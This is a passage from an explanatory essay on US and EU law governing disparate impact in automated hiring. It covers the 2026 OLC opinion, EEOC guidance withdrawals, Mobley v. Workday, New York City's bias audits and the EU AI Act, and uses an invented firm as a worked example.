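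The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on 9 June 2026, at the EEOC's request. It did not conclude that Congress's disparate-impact provisions are void. It concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of them is unconstitutional, because it pressures employers to make decisions by race, and proposed three limits:

- A practice is justified if it is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar procedures are presumed to be job-related.
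- The applicant must prove that the particular practice caused the gap, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- The applicant must prove that an alternative would be equally effective, including in its cost. If that is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

On this reading, the invented firm would face little legal risk, because a strong résumé makes success four times as likely, much more than the Office requires. The firm could also argue that unequal schooling caused the gap, although applicants could answer that the schooling matters only because the firm selects on résumés.

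The Office relied heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision that narrowed liability for discriminatory results under the Voting Rights Act. Whether courts will extend that reasoning to employment is uncertain. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says the Office's opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in legislation. Christopher Patrick, a lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, says private plaintiffs can still sue.

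The EEOC has since withdrawn much of its older guidance:

- It rescinded its 1979 affirmative-action guidelines with effect from 6 July 2026. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith.
- On 28 October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on using arrest and conviction records in hiring.
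- On 8 December, as NPR reported, it voted by two to one to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against, said the change would make discrimination "harder to prove".

The commission also plans to withdraw its interpretation of the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. Ogletree Deakins noted in July that the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. According to the agenda, the change would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines. Withdrawal would remove an accepted method of showing that a test is job-related, but employers would still need to show job-relatedness in court.

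These changes leave employers unsure whether to keep looking for gaps, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes. Former agency leaders cited in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) call the opinion a risk to employers. Ogletree Deakins advise firms to keep collecting and analysing workforce data through their lawyers, and to retain their validation records. That seems sensible, since a firm that stops measuring its selection rates can still be sued over them and will have less evidence for its defence.

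### *Mobley v. Workday*

Private lawsuits matter more when the government stops enforcing a rule. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in federal court in California in 2023, Derek Mobley sued a company that supplies hiring software. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who reports having anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's system and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

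Workday argued that it was not the employer, but in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that a software company could be liable as an employer's agent if the employer had delegated to it the traditional job of screening applicants. She allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue but dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed provisionally on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. She did not decide in either ruling whether Workday's software had discriminated.

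The age claim rests on a different statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly excluded that statute from its analysis because age classifications receive less constitutional scrutiny than racial ones. Courts disagree about whether the statute's disparate-impact rule protects job applicants as well as employees. Two federal appeals courts have held that it does not protect applicants, but a federal court in California allowed an applicant's disparate-impact claim in 2017.

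For an employer that buys a tool, the agency ruling means that its vendor may share the liability, not that the employer escapes it.

### State laws and New York City's audits

States can still apply their own rules despite the federal withdrawal. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for them. California regulations that took effect in October 2025 apply the state's discrimination law, including disparate impact, to automated hiring systems. Under these regulations, whether an employer tested for bias is also relevant to a claim. An employer that hires in several states may therefore need measurements that federal officials view with suspicion.

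New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that the tool is being used. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, so a tool that plays a smaller part may not need an audit.

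The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median instead of the selection rate. The invented firm's median score is 0.2, so the share above it is 50% for A and 25% for B. The impact ratio is 0.5 by either method. Auditors must calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women.

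The city sets no minimum ratio. The firm could publish its 0.5 and continue to use the model, although the figure might attract a lawsuit under another law. The audit also leaves out most of what earlier sections measured:

- It does not require error rates or calibration, so it would not reveal that the firm interviews 80% of good workers from A and 57% from B.
- It does not ask whether the tool predicts performance. A lottery would have impact ratios close to 1.
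- It does not cover age or disability, which are both at issue in *Mobley*.
- An employer using a tool for the first time can rely on an audit of other employers' data, whose applicants may be quite unlike its own.

A firm that used separate cut-offs for each group to equalise selection rates would get a perfect ratio of 1 in New York's audit, but would probably violate the 1991 federal ban on such cut-offs.

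### Discrimination law and the AI Act in the European Union

EU law calls the equivalent of disparate impact *indirect discrimination*. Directives on race, sex and other characteristics prohibit a neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The directives do not require intent and set no numerical threshold like four-fifths.

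The firm's highest-score rule clearly disadvantages B. Finding good workers is a legitimate aim, and résumés help achieve it, so the dispute would probably be about necessity. If a work test would serve the firm just as well and exclude fewer members of B, selecting on résumés alone might not be necessary. Requiring necessity is more demanding than the Office of Legal Counsel's standard, under which a practice only has to be helpful.

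EU law also permits *positive action* to compensate for disadvantage, within limits that the European Court of Justice set in cases about jobs for women. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer had to consider each man's individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that gave posts to women who were less qualified than male candidates.

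If courts applied the same limits to race, the firm could not equalise selection rates by replacing 125 strong applicants from A with 125 weak ones from B. If it had only 500 interviews to offer, it might be able to favour strong applicants from B over equally strong ones from A, but it could not do so automatically. A model that added a fixed bonus for group B would therefore not be acceptable unless someone also looked at individual cases.

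The EU's AI Act adds duties for companies that build or use hiring systems. It classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and have suitable statistical properties for the people the system will be used on. Employers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and tell candidates about its use.

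This duty partly determines the target population, since a record of past hires that badly misrepresents applicants would be hard to defend. Importance weights could help a provider meet the duty. But the Act does not specify whether the resulting model should have equal selection rates, equal error rates or calibrated scores.

The duties for high-risk hiring systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The directives on discrimination already apply.

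### Legal choices between values

Legislatures and courts cannot avoid the conflict between fairness criteria, so they also choose among values. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court gave weight to a rule's effects on groups. The 1991 ban protects individuals from having their scores changed because of race, whatever caused the difference between the groups. The Office of Legal Counsel puts most weight on intent, and New York City puts most weight on letting the public see selection rates. EU judges weigh an employer's aims against the disadvantage its rule creates.

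These choices can change while the facts stay the same. The Office's June 2026 opinion made the federal government's view of what an employer must justify much narrower, although nobody had learned anything new about how résumés predict performance. A court could reject that view, or a later administration could reverse it, also without new evidence about applicants.

The law rules out some options. An employer that believes equal selection rates are morally required may still not be allowed to achieve them through separate cut-offs. But the law usually leaves several other options open. The invented firm could probably defend its highest-score rule in an American court by showing that résumés predict performance. That defence would not answer an applicant from B who asks why the firm relies on résumés that reflect unequal schooling when it could have offered a work test.
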